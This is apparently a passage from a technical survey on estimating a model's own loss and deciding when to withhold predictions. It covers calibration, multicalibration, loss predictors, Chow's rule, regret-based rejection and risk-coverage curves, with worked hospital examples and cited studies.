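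Even when a model is calibrated, its estimated loss can also be far off for subgroups. For example, a model might give every patient in a ward a 95% chance of survival. Half the patients are over 80, and 90% of them survive. The other half are younger, and all of them survive. The model is calibrated, and its estimated log loss of 0.20 is exactly right for the ward as a whole, but the actual average is 0.35 for the older patients and 0.05 for the younger ones.

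### Entropy and the rate of wrong classifications

Two classical results in information theory relate 0–1 loss to conditional entropy, which is the entropy of the true distribution of outcomes for each input, averaged over inputs. Logarithms here are to base 2, so entropy is in bits.

Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, date it to 1952 and give it as

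conditional entropy ≤ h(e) + e log₂(m − 1),

where e is the error rate, m is the number of classes and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The last term allows for uncertainty about which of the wrong classes is the true one, and it is zero when there are only two classes. The inequality holds for any classifier, so if the outcomes are highly uncertain, no classifier can have a very low error rate.

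The other result is an upper bound, but only on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with the same inputs. The Bayes error is at most half the conditional entropy. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit this bound to Baladová, Chu and Chueh, and Hellman and Raviv.

Two imaginary wards show how loose the bounds are. In one, every patient has a 90% chance of survival. In the other, 80% of the patients are certain to survive and the other 20% each have a 50% chance. The best classifier is wrong for 10% of patients in both wards.

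| | Conditional entropy in bits | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Bayes error | Half the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient at 90% | 0.469 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Some certain, some at 50% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Fano's inequality is exact when the predictions for all patients are equally uncertain, and the half-entropy bound is exact when all the uncertainty comes from a few coin-toss cases. In the ward with coin-toss cases, withholding those predictions, a fifth of the total, removes every error. In the other ward, no rule can identify the errors in advance.

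The half-entropy bound can be useless when there are many classes. For 1,000 equally likely classes, it gives a maximum error rate of 4.98, but an error rate can never exceed 1. Sason and Verdú also list the bound 1 − exp(−H), with H in nats, which gives the exact error rate of 0.999 in this case.

Both results concern the true distribution of outcomes. Suppose a model gives every patient in the evenly uncertain ward a 99% chance of survival. The entropy of that prediction is 0.081 bits, which would put the half-entropy bound on the error rate at 4%, but the model is wrong for 10% of the patients. Hu and Xing also point out that the error rate of a classifier that isn't optimal can exceed the bound even when the bound is calculated from the true distribution. For example, a classifier that predicted death for everyone in this ward would be wrong 90% of the time.

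Reported entropy can replace the true entropy only if the model's probabilities are right. Calibration is enough if we treat the forecast as the only information available about each patient. The bounds then hold for the average reported entropy, but still not separately for older and younger patients.

### Training another model to predict the loss

A hospital that doubts the model's estimate of its own loss could train another model on past cases to predict that loss. *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a loss predictor can be more accurate than self-entropy. The loss predictor's advantage is the mean squared error of self-entropy as an estimate of the actual loss, minus the loss predictor's mean squared error. A positive advantage means the loss predictor is more accurate.

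Loss predictors differ in what information they use. A prediction-only loss predictor uses only the forecast. An input-aware one also uses the features that the original model received, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A representation-aware one uses both of these and a further description of the patient, which can be internal, such as the values in the last layers of the original network, or external, such as the output of another network or a doctor's assessment.

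The researchers connect the advantage to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, such as patients over 80, as well as overall. Formally, a weight function c assigns each case a number between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value, over an agreed set of weight functions, of

| average of (y − p) × c |.

If the weights can depend only on the forecast, this measures ordinary calibration. If they can also depend on the patient's features, it can expose errors that cancel out across the whole ward. In the ward with the older and younger patients, let the weight c be 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for the rest. The older patients survive 5 percentage points less often than predicted and make up half the ward, so the violation is 0.025. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that multicalibration over a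 rich set of groups also implies low loss, which calibration alone does not.

The main theorem applies to proper losses between 0 and 1:

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

The weight functions come from the loss predictors. If a loss predictor estimates f, its weight function is (f − H(p))H′(p). The upper bound also allows mixing the loss predictors with self-entropy in different proportions.

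The actual loss equals the self-entropy H(p) plus (y − p)H′(p). A loss predictor can therefore do better than self-entropy only by raising its estimates where the second term tends to be positive, or lowering them where it tends to be negative. Any such pattern is also a pattern in y − p, so it identifies cases where the forecasts are systematically wrong. Conversely, anyone who finds such a pattern can add a small correction to H(p). If the calibration violation has size β, the corrected estimate has an advantage of at least β² over self-entropy.

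For squared loss in the same ward, self-entropy is 0.0475 for every patient, but the conditional risk is 0.0925 for patients over 80 and 0.0025 for the others. A loss predictor that uses age can learn these two risks, which differ by a factor of 37. Doing so lowers the average squared error by only 0.002 from self-entropy's 0.0385, because nearly all of that error comes from not knowing which individual patients will die. A hospital that tests a loss predictor could therefore see a very small improvement and miss a large difference between groups.

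A loss predictor that beats self-entropy can be used to improve the original forecasts. The hospital could lower the forecast for patients over 80 from 95% to 90% and raise the others to 100%, after which no loss predictor that uses only age and the forecast would beat self-entropy. The same reasoning applies to networks with one output for the prediction and another for the expected loss. If the loss output is much better than self-entropy at the end of training, the prediction output could be improved. Gollakota and colleagues add that the loss output may still help during training by revealing where the predictions are wrong.

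The theorem extends to other losses. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adapts it to 0–1 loss to study when a classifier can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Gollakota and colleagues prove that one suitably trained model can have self-entropies that nearly match the best loss predictor for every loss in a family. That family excludes losses that change very steeply with the forecast, so it includes log loss only if the developer limits how extreme the forecasts can be.

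### Blind spots

A model can estimate its loss perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every patient a 50% chance of survival, its squared loss is 0.25 and its log loss is 0.693 for each patient, whether or not the patient survives. Self-entropy, the expected loss calculated from the predicted probabilities, equals these values exactly, even if 99% of the patients survive.

This happens wherever H′(p) = 0, because the loss is then the same for both outcomes. Gollakota and colleagues call these points blind spots and show that every strictly proper loss has only one. The problem also affects forecasts near the blind spot, where H′(p) is small and even a large calibration error barely changes the expected loss. They suggest auditing a model with several losses that have different blind spots.

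The blind spot at 50% is fairly harmless for limiting log loss, since the loss there can't exceed 0.693. It matters much more if the hospital uses the forecasts to make decisions, because a patient with a 99% chance of survival may need very different care from one with a 50% chance.

### Experiments on credit and marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relation on two public data sets, one about credit-card defaults and one about a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor to estimate each model's squared loss. They measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one data set and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They used the worst subgroup's calibration error as the multicalibration error.

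Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with a higher multicalibration error. For poorly calibrated models, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. These results fit the theorem, but the study checked only a few subgroups, so a model with a low measured error could still fail in others.

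Developers can also reduce multicalibration error in large systems. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that Meta has used on hundreds of models. In live comparisons with Platt scaling, a simpler method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one curve, MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of 27 models. On another Meta platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models. These improvements in average loss don't show that the forecasts became calibrated for every group.

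Making a model more accurate doesn't always improve its estimate of its own loss. Suppose the developer of the ward's model corrects only the younger patients' forecasts, from 95% to 100%. The average squared loss falls from 0.0475 to 0.0463, but the average self-entropy falls to 0.0238, about half the actual loss. This happens because the older patients' forecasts are still too optimistic, and the younger patients' forecasts no longer have an opposite error to offset that. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves more generally that a predictor can support good decisions under many different losses without being calibrated, but that its simulated losses match the real ones, in the sense the paper studies, only if it is calibrated and its forecasts are right on average within the relevant groups.

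### Information the model never had

Now suppose that the patients in one half of the ward have a history of heart failure, those in the other half do not, and the model never received this information. No loss predictor that uses only the model's inputs can then separate the two groups, although a hospital with the patients' records can do so easily.

Gollakota and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer trains a network on X-rays from several hospitals to detect a medical condition. A hospital that uses the network may have far less computing power than the developer, but it also has medical histories and doctors' observations. Even if the network is multicalibrated with respect to very complex functions of the X-ray, a simple loss predictor that uses the medical history may estimate the network's loss more accurately than its self-entropy does.

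This is probably the best reason for a hospital to train its own loss predictor. The hospital could also use the extra information to correct the forecasts, which would often help more than a warning that they are unreliable. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies a related gain for ambiguous requests. It measures how much the lowest achievable loss would fall if the person explained what they meant.

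### Comparing estimated losses with actual losses

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether language models' entropy matches their log loss. They compared the entropy of text the models generated with the models' log loss on text written by people. The test covered four families of open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. For models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), entropy was higher than log loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. The gap was hardly smaller for larger models on ordinary text, but it did shrink on code. The researchers estimate that, at the rate of improvement typical of text, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

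Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Whether a model's entropy was too high or too low therefore depended on how the developer had trained it. This comparison is a harsher test than the one for the ward, because a language model continues from text that includes its own early mistakes, which can make its later predictions more uncertain.

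*Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of estimating the conditional risk of individual predictions. One calculates the expected loss from estimated class probabilities, as self-entropy does, but the probabilities can come from a different model. The other trains a network directly on the losses of past predictions. Each past case provides only one loss, which is a noisy estimate of the expected loss for that input.

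They tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table shows the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual losses of a weak classifier, a simple convolutional network (CNN) with an average loss of 1.30. EfficientNet is a stronger image classifier.

| How the researchers estimated the loss | Average error |
|---|---|
| CNN probabilities | 0.96 |
| EfficientNet probabilities | 0.28 |
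| EfficientNet probabilities after Platt scaling | 1.71 |
| CNN trained on past losses | 2.36 |
| Regression on a trained CNN's last layer | 1.09 |
| EfficientNet trained on past losses | 2.77 |

The EfficientNet probabilities gave by far the best estimates, but a developer with a stronger classifier would usually do better to use its predictions directly. The networks trained from scratch on past losses did very badly. Always guessing a loss of zero would have given an average error of 1.30, so their failure may be due more to how the researchers trained them than to the method. The results were also closer with a stronger classifier. Under squared error, one of the probability-based estimates scored 1.92, slightly worse than all three regressions.

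Platt scaling made the estimates much worse. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest this is because it corrects probabilities for groups and can distort them for individual images. That explanation seems incomplete, since a simple adjustment fitted to labelled images should rarely make estimates so much worse.

A model that predicts a number without probabilities has no self-entropy, so developers have to estimate its loss another way. The variance of the outcome isn't enough, because a model can have large losses even where the outcome varies little. *LOCUS* (2026) gives an example in which this happens because a linear model doesn't fit the data in one region. For each input, the paper's method estimates a high quantile of the loss, which is a level the loss should rarely exceed, rather than the average loss.

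Vasilyev and colleagues instead estimated the average loss at each input, using eight public data sets with numerical outcomes. On a data set about the energy use of buildings, they tried several estimators of a linear model's squared loss. A linear estimator had an average error of 7.87, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average error of 2.41. They then deferred every prediction whose estimated loss was above 1 and counted each deferral as a loss of 1. With the linear estimator, the average loss per case was 1.46, which is worse than the average of 1 from deferring everything. The random forest reduced it to 0.85 without changing the linear model's predictions.

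## When withholding lowers expected loss

The test on building energy use counted every deferral as a loss of 1. Any system that withholds predictions loses something by deferring. In a hospital, for example, a doctor has to look at the case or a patient has to wait for another test. Withholding lowers the average loss only when it avoids more loss than the deferrals add. A lower average doesn't limit the loss from any single prediction that the hospital still uses.

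### The accounting identity

Let r(x) be the conditional risk of the model's prediction on input x, and let c(x) be the expected cost of withholding that prediction, in the same units. If the hospital uses every prediction, its expected loss is the average of r(x). If it withholds a set of cases W, each case in W contributes c(x) instead of r(x), and nothing changes for the others. Therefore

change in expected loss = share of cases in W × (average c(x) in W − average r(x) in W).

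Withholding a set of predictions lowers expected loss exactly when the average conditional risk in the set exceeds the average of c(x), the loss from withholding. This holds for any model and any way of choosing the set. But the condition uses the true conditional risk, which a hospital can only estimate, and c(x) has to cover everything that follows from withholding, including any reviewer mistakes.

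The identity implies that withholding a single case x changes the expected loss in proportion to c(x) − r(x). The best policy is therefore to withhold every case with r(x) above c(x) and use the predictions for the rest. When c(x) is the same for every case, this policy is Chow's rule, the optimum rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct classification has a loss of 0, the conditional risk is the probability of an error. The rule then withholds a prediction when the top probability is below 1 − c, where c is the loss from withholding. With two outcomes, the top probability is at least 50%, so withholding never lowers expected loss if c is above 0.5. Under log loss with correct probabilities, setting c to 0.5 means withholding forecasts with an entropy above 0.5, which are those between about 20% and 80%.

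### A thousand cases

Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and a withheld prediction carries a loss of 2. Chow's rule is then to withhold a prediction when its probability of error is above 20%. Of 1,000 cases, 700 have a 1% chance of error, 200 have a 10% chance and 100 have a 35% chance.

| Cases withheld | Expected errors | Loss from errors | Cost of withholding | Total | Error rate on used predictions |
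|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 620 | 0 | 620 | 6.2% |
| The 100 at 35% | 27 | 270 | 200 | 470 | 3.0% |
| The 100 at 35% and the 200 at 10% | 7 | 70 | 600 | 670 | 1.0% |

As the hospital withholds more predictions, the error rate on those it uses keeps falling, but the total loss falls and then rises. Withholding the 200 cases with a 10% error rate adds 400 to the loss and prevents 20 errors that would have added 200. A hospital that judged the system by selective risk alone would choose the last row, where the total loss is higher than if it withheld nothing.

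The identity gives the same answer for the 300 cases together, because their average conditional risk is 1.83, just under the cost of 2. If the cost of withholding were 1.5 instead, withholding all 300 would lower the total from 620 to 520, but withholding only the 100 riskiest would lower it to 420. Withholding a whole set can therefore lower the total even when the set includes cases that the hospital should not withhold.

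The hospital doesn't need a precise figure for the loss from withholding here, because the middle row is best for any value between 1 and 3.5. In practice, cases will fall at every level of risk, so the best threshold will change with that figure. But a wrong choice on a case near the threshold adds little expected loss, because issuing the prediction and withholding it have nearly the same expected loss there.

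Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases withheld at each threshold. Cases at a threshold t have an error probability of t, so if lowering the threshold slightly from 10% withholds another 50 patients, it prevents about five errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without any labelled cases, provided the probabilities are right.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends comparing systems across thresholds by generalized risk, which is the number of errors among used predictions divided by the number of all cases. For the three rows, it is 6.2%, 2.7% and 0.7%. Unlike selective risk, it never rises when a system withholds more predictions. It still leaves out the loss from withholding, which can be added to get the average loss per case. That average is the loss per error times the generalized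 risk, plus the loss per withheld prediction times the share withheld.

### Measuring the cost

The losses of 10 and 2 are invented. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure such losses for hate-speech moderation. After a pilot, they surveyed 136 people about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. Half used magnitude estimation, choosing their own numbers and doubling the number when they agreed or disagreed twice as strongly.

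| Platform's decision | Value to users |
|---|---|
| Leaves up a harmless post | 36.32 |
| Flags hate speech | 18.15 |
| Holds a post for a human moderator | −4.82 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 |
| Misses hate speech | −28.08 |

(The researchers write that users mind wrongful flagging more than missed hate speech, but these ratings show the reverse.)

They then used the values to choose confidence thresholds for three classifiers, each tested on tweets from the same source as its training data and on tweets from another source. In five of the six tests, the best policy was never to withhold. The accounting identity explains why. If a classifier is only 50% sure that a post is harmless, leaving it up has an expected value of 4.12, and flagging a post at 50% confidence has an expected value of 0.73. On these ratings, both are better than withholding the prediction and sending the post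 to a human moderator, which has a value of −4.82.

That conclusion seems wrong, probably because the calculation counts the benefit to the platform of a correct automatic decision but not of the correct decision a moderator may make later. Lammerts and colleagues also ran a version that gives correct decisions a value of zero, so that only errors and delays count. In that version, Chow's rule withholds a calibrated classifier's "hateful" label below 71% confidence and its "harmless" label below 83%.

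In the tests on tweets from the familiar source, the best single threshold was between 79% and 83%, close to those figures. It withheld 20% to 32% of predictions and raised accuracy on the rest from about 85% to about 93%. On tweets from the other source, the best threshold withheld at least 98% of predictions because the classifiers made so many confident errors. The losses assigned to each outcome were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the conditional risk.

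### When one mistake is worse than another

Suppose the loss is 100 for a missed disease, 10 for a needless treatment, 4 for a referral to a specialist and 0 for a correct decision. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 100p for leaving the patient untreated and 10(1 − p) for treating. Referral has the lowest expected loss when both of these exceed 4, which happens when p is between 0.04 and 0.6.

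| Probability of disease | Entropy | Expected cost of not treating | Expected cost of treating | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.098 | 2 | 9.8 | Don't treat |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 5 | 9.5 | Refer |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 10 | 9 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50 | 5 | Refer |
| 0.62 | 0.664 | 62 | 3.8 | Treat |

The hospital should refer the patient with a 5% predicted probability of disease, even though the model's prediction is fairly certain. It should treat the patient at 62%, although that prediction is very uncertain. No entropy threshold gives both decisions, because any threshold low enough to refer the patient at 5% also refers the one at 62%. The uncertainty about the second patient's diagnosis doesn't matter much for the decision, because treating a healthy patient causes little loss.

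Referral lowers expected loss the most at a probability of about 9%, where treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 9.09. The entropy at that probability is 0.305, less than half its maximum.

When both mistakes are equally bad, the band of cases to review is centred on a predicted probability of 50%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows this for calibrated probabilities and a reviewer who never errs. Under those conditions, reviewing a case with predicted probability p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, so a team with time for only a few reviews should start with the forecasts closest to 50%. With the unequal costs above, the team should start with patients whose predicted probability is near 9%.

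Muric and Minton's simulations also show what can go wrong when the objective ignores false positives. They measured success by the expected number of true positives in 10,000 artificial cases, and found that the upper threshold of the review band made little difference. They attribute this to the shape of the score distributions, but under their formula the upper threshold can't affect the total at all, because a true positive counts the same whether a reviewer or the system identifies it. By this measure, the best policy is to call every case positive and review none of them. They note that the framework also works with total correct decisions or a weighted sum of costs.

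Medicine has used a band of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities from the reliability and risks of a test and from the benefits and risks of treatment. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between.

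*A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (Ebell, Locatelli and Senn, 2015) estimated the thresholds that doctors use. In the study, 200 clinicians read descriptions of patients with randomly varied probabilities of disease and chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the threshold for ruling the disease out was 3.8% among American doctors and 0.7% among Swiss doctors, and the threshold for ruling it in was 76% and 58%, respectively.

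If the test is perfect, the American thresholds imply that a missed case is about six times as bad as a needless treatment, and the Swiss thresholds imply that it is about 60 times as bad. The gap between the two lower thresholds wasn't statistically significant, so the difference in ratios may be partly due to chance. Still, doctors evidently don't share one set of losses that a developer could build into a model.

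### Fixing a cost, a target risk or a target coverage

A hospital may not know how much loss to assign to a withheld prediction. It can instead set a target for selective risk and use as many predictions as possible, or set a target for coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both formulations lead to the same form of rule as assigning a loss to withholding: use the prediction when its conditional risk is below a threshold, withhold it when the risk is above the threshold, and choose at random, with a suitable probability, when the risk equals the threshold.

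At a given coverage, a system minimizes selective risk by using the cases with the lowest conditional risk. Suppose it instead uses a case with a 35% chance of error and withholds one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged. Such a swap is possible unless the system already uses the cases with the lowest conditional risk.

The threshold differs among the three formulations. Here are three policies for the same 1,000 cases, still with a loss of 10 for each error and 2 for each withheld case.

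| What the hospital fixes | Error probability at the threshold | Cases used | Error rate on used predictions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A withholding cost of 2 | 20% | 900 | 3.0% | 470 |
| An error rate of at most 5% | 35% | 960 | 5.0% | 560 |
| Coverage of at least 80% | 10% | 800 | 2.1% | 570 |

The 5% target leads to a threshold of 35% because the 700 easy cases lower the average enough to allow some high-risk ones. The hospital uses the predictions for 60 of the 100 riskiest cases, chosen at random. Patients might reasonably object to this random selection, but it is needed only when many cases have exactly the same conditional risk.

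Each target also implies a loss for every withheld case. In this example, a hospital that aims for a 5% error rate acts as if that loss were 3.5, and one that aims for 80% coverage acts as if it were 1. If the true loss is 2, both targets lead to a higher total loss than the policy in the top row. The equivalence therefore applies only to the form of the rule, and a hospital can still lose a lot if it chooses a target without checking the withholding loss it implies.

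### Scores that only need the right order

To pick the cases with the lowest risk, a system needs to know only their order. Franc and colleagues call s a proper uncertainty score if, for every pair of inputs,

r(x) < r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′).

Such a score can replace the conditional risk in the rule if the threshold changes to match. The score can run from 0 to 1,000 and need not be interpretable as a probability. For a target coverage of 80%, the hospital can withhold the highest-scoring fifth of cases. If withholding instead carries a fixed loss, the hospital needs labelled cases to find which score corresponds to a conditional risk of 2.

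Whether a score is proper depends on the loss. With two outcomes, correct probabilities and equal error costs, entropy orders cases correctly, because entropy and the chance of error both rise as the predicted probability approaches 50%. It fails with the unequal costs above, and can also fail for 0–1 loss with three classes. A forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.693 and a 50% chance of error, while a forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a higher entropy, 0.950, but only a 40% chance of error.

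Errors in the probabilities can change the order too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a model's diagnoses of pneumonia are wrong twice as often as its probabilities imply, and its diagnoses of heart failure half as often. To withhold every diagnosis with a true error probability above 20%, the hospital would have to withhold pneumonia diagnoses with a stated error probability above 10% and heart-failure diagnoses with one above 40%, which a single threshold can't do. Separate thresholds gave better results than a single threshold on remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors, but they can correct only errors that differ between classes.

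### Minimizing regret instead of loss

Chow's rule withholds a prediction when the expected loss is high, even if nobody could have made a better one. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose withholding a prediction when its expected regret exceeds a chosen threshold δ. Regret is the model's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor, which uses the same inputs but knows the true distribution of outcomes.

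They split the expected loss into two parts,

T = A + E,

where T is the total expected loss, A is the expected loss of the best possible predictor and E is the expected regret. All three are averages over the models that remain plausible given the training data. For squared loss E is the spread, and for log loss it is mutual information, so the rule gives a justification for two scores that developers were already using.

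Patients C and D in the earlier table both have a forecast of 50%, so a rule based on total loss treats them alike. But if the five models fairly represent the possibilities the data leave open, the regret under squared loss is zero for C, whose models all agree, and 0.08 for D. With δ at 0.05, the system gives the forecast for C and withholds the one for D.

Under 0–1 loss, regret can be zero even when the models disagree. If one model gives a 60% risk of death and another gives 90%, both predict death, so learning which risk is right wouldn't change the prediction.

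The regret rule makes sense for a hospital that cares about loss if it can pass a case to an expert who knows the true distribution and charges a fee of δ. The expected loss from withholding is then A + δ, because even the expert can't predict the random part of the outcome. Since T = A + E, withholding lowers expected loss when T > A + δ, which is the same as E > δ. The regret rule is therefore the case-by-case rule with a withholding loss that is higher for noisier cases. Chow's rule uses the same withholding loss for every case, which suits an option such as a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis for the same price every time.

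Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a straight line fitted to ten noisy points, most of them near x = 0. The noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², or 2.66 at x = 0. A system that withholds predictions whose total expected squared loss exceeds 2 therefore gives no answer at x = 0, even though most of its training data is nearby. The regret there is only about 0.3 by a rough calculation, so a system that withholds predictions whose regret exceeds 1 does answer. That system withholds predictions far from the data, where the ten points leave the line's position uncertain.

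The regret rule can accept predictions with very large losses, because it controls only their average excess loss over the best possible predictor. If the outcome is very noisy, the average loss on accepted predictions can be high no matter how small the regret is.

A simulation with 3,000 trials, using artificial data from randomly drawn cubic curves, compared the regret rule with a rule based on total expected loss and one that treated a single fitted curve as the truth. At every size of training set, the regret rule had the lowest average regret across all levels of coverage. With little data, it was almost identical to the rule based on total loss, because lack of data then accounted for most of the loss.

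This is weak evidence that the rule would help in practice, because the test measured regret, which the rule is designed to minimize, and the learner knew both the right family of curves and the exact amount of noise. Franc and Paplham present the experiment as a proof of concept. The estimate of regret can also be wrong if none of the models is close to the truth. If they all give a patient a 3% risk of death and the true risk is 30%, the estimated regret is zero, but the true regret under log loss is 0.46.

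### Loss and regret on real images

True regret is hard to measure because most data sets record only one outcome per case. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses images that many people had labelled, including 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. It treats the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution.

They also proved that a system with a limit on both average loss and average regret should rank cases by

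(1 − λ)A + λE,

where A and E are now the true values and λ is between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this ranks cases by total loss, as Chow's rule does, and at λ = 1 it ranks them by regret alone. For patients C and D, λ = ½ gives a tie, and any higher value withholds D first.

In practice, the choice between reducing loss and reducing regret often made little difference. The researchers ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by how well they did each. On the photographs, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order, because the images with the highest expected loss mostly also had the highest regret.

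The rankings agreed less when the models were better. On a group of smaller image collections, training on the full distribution of people's labels, instead of one label per image, cut regret's typical share of the loss from 59% to 37%. More of the remaining loss then came from images that people disagreed about. In one collection, Treeversity#6, the correlation between the rankings fell to 0.25. A hospital with a weak model can therefore expect similar results from either rule, but the choice matters more as the model improves.

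Separate estimates of A and E helped little, even where loss and regret differed clearly. In two such collections, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-offs than its best single estimate, and both remained far from ideal.

High regret was also a poor guide to which images people should label next. On the smaller collections, choosing images by their true regret usually did no better than choosing at random, and choosing by the entropy of the model's prediction generally yielded more useful ones. Regret measures how much the model could improve on one image, but a new label is most valuable when it improves predictions on many other images.

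## How well the uncertainty score ranks errors

A threshold rule uses a prediction if its uncertainty score is low enough and withholds it otherwise. At a given coverage, the rule's decisions depend only on the order of the scores, so its performance depends on how well that order separates high-loss predictions from low-loss ones. A good order lowers selective risk, which is the average loss on the predictions used, but it doesn't limit the loss on any one of them.

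### When a stricter threshold can't raise selective risk

Sort the cases into groups by their uncertainty score, starting with the most confident, and let m₁, m₂, …, mₖ be the groups' average losses. Suppose that less confident groups never have a lower average loss, so m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₖ. If the hospital uses the first j groups, its selective risk Rⱼ is a weighted average of m₁ to mⱼ. If it then withholds group j as well, the selective risk becomes Rⱼ₋₁, a weighted average of m₁ to mⱼ₋₁. None of these exceeds mⱼ, so Rⱼ₋₁ ≤ mⱼ. But Rⱼ is a weighted average of Rⱼ₋₁ and mⱼ, so it must lie between them:

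Rⱼ₋₁ ≤ Rⱼ ≤ mⱼ.

A stricter threshold therefore can't raise selective risk. The proof works for any loss and doesn't require calibration. A badly overconfident model still satisfies the condition if its less confident predictions are wrong at least as often as its more confident ones.

An uncertainty score ranks errors poorly when the model makes many of its errors with high confidence. For example, a model that classifies 100 patients might get six of its 20 most confident predictions wrong because those six patients have a rare disease that looks like a common one.

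| Model's confidence | Patients | Errors | Error rate if the hospital uses this group and all more confident ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Medium | 50 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Low | 30 | 6 | 14% |

Withholding the low-confidence predictions lowers the error rate from 14% to 11.4%. Withholding the medium-confidence ones too raises it to 30%.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) states the same monotonicity result for a system that checks scientific claims, and calls the condition on the ranking mild. The condition failed in the paper's own experiments on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, where all six language models tested had a higher error rate at 90% and at 80% coverage than when they answered everything. For FLAN-T5, the most accurate of the six, the error rate rose from 44% at full coverage to 45.1% at 90% and 46.3% at 80%. The least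 confident fifth of its answers must therefore have been wrong only about 35% of the time. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, withholding a fifth of the answers instead lowered the error rate from about 60% to about 50%.

The way the system calculates confidence may explain the failure. It splits each question into conditions, and another model scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. The confidence in the answer is the largest difference between support and contradiction among the critical conditions. One critical condition with clear evidence is therefore enough to make the whole answer look certain, even if there is no evidence for or against the others.

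### Risk–coverage curves and the perfect-ordering limit

A risk–coverage curve shows selective risk at every level of coverage. For n labelled cases, it plots the average loss of the i least uncertain cases against a coverage of i/n, for each i from 1 to n. For the 100 patients above, selective risk is 30% at 20% coverage, 11.4% at 70% and 14% at 100%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average of its n values. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk if someone picks the target coverage at random. The area therefore gives equal weight to 5% coverage, which few hospitals would choose, and 90% coverage, which many might.

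With 0–1 loss, the model's overall accuracy limits how good the curve can be. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. An ideal ranking puts all 900 correct predictions before the 100 errors, so accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to 90%. At 95% coverage the hospital uses 950 predictions, of which 900 are correct, and accuracy is 94.7%. In general, for overall accuracy a and coverage c, this perfect-ordering limit is

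1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

Reaching the limit usually requires knowing in advance which predictions will be wrong. This is impossible in the earlier example of a ward where every patient has a 90% chance of survival.

If predictions are ranked at random, expected accuracy stays at the model's overall accuracy, a, at every coverage level, and the area between that flat line and the limit is −a ln a. For a model with 90% accuracy, this area is about 0.095, so a score with a gap area near 0.095 is hardly better than withholding predictions at random, and one with a gap area near zero is close to ideal.

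### Five sources of the gap

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot name five sources of the gap between a system's accuracy and the perfect-ordering limit.

| Source | What goes wrong | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes | Even the best classifier makes errors on ambiguous inputs | Several labels per case |
| A limited model | The model misses patterns that a better one would learn | A larger network or pretraining |
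| Ranking error | Some likely errors get lower uncertainty scores than likely correct predictions | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
| Sampling variation | Too few labelled cases to measure accuracy or set a threshold | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or new cases differ from old ones | Better training, or adaptation to the new cases |

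Sampling variation affects coverage as well as accuracy. If a hospital sets a threshold for 80% coverage using 400 cases, its actual coverage will typically be off by about two percentage points.

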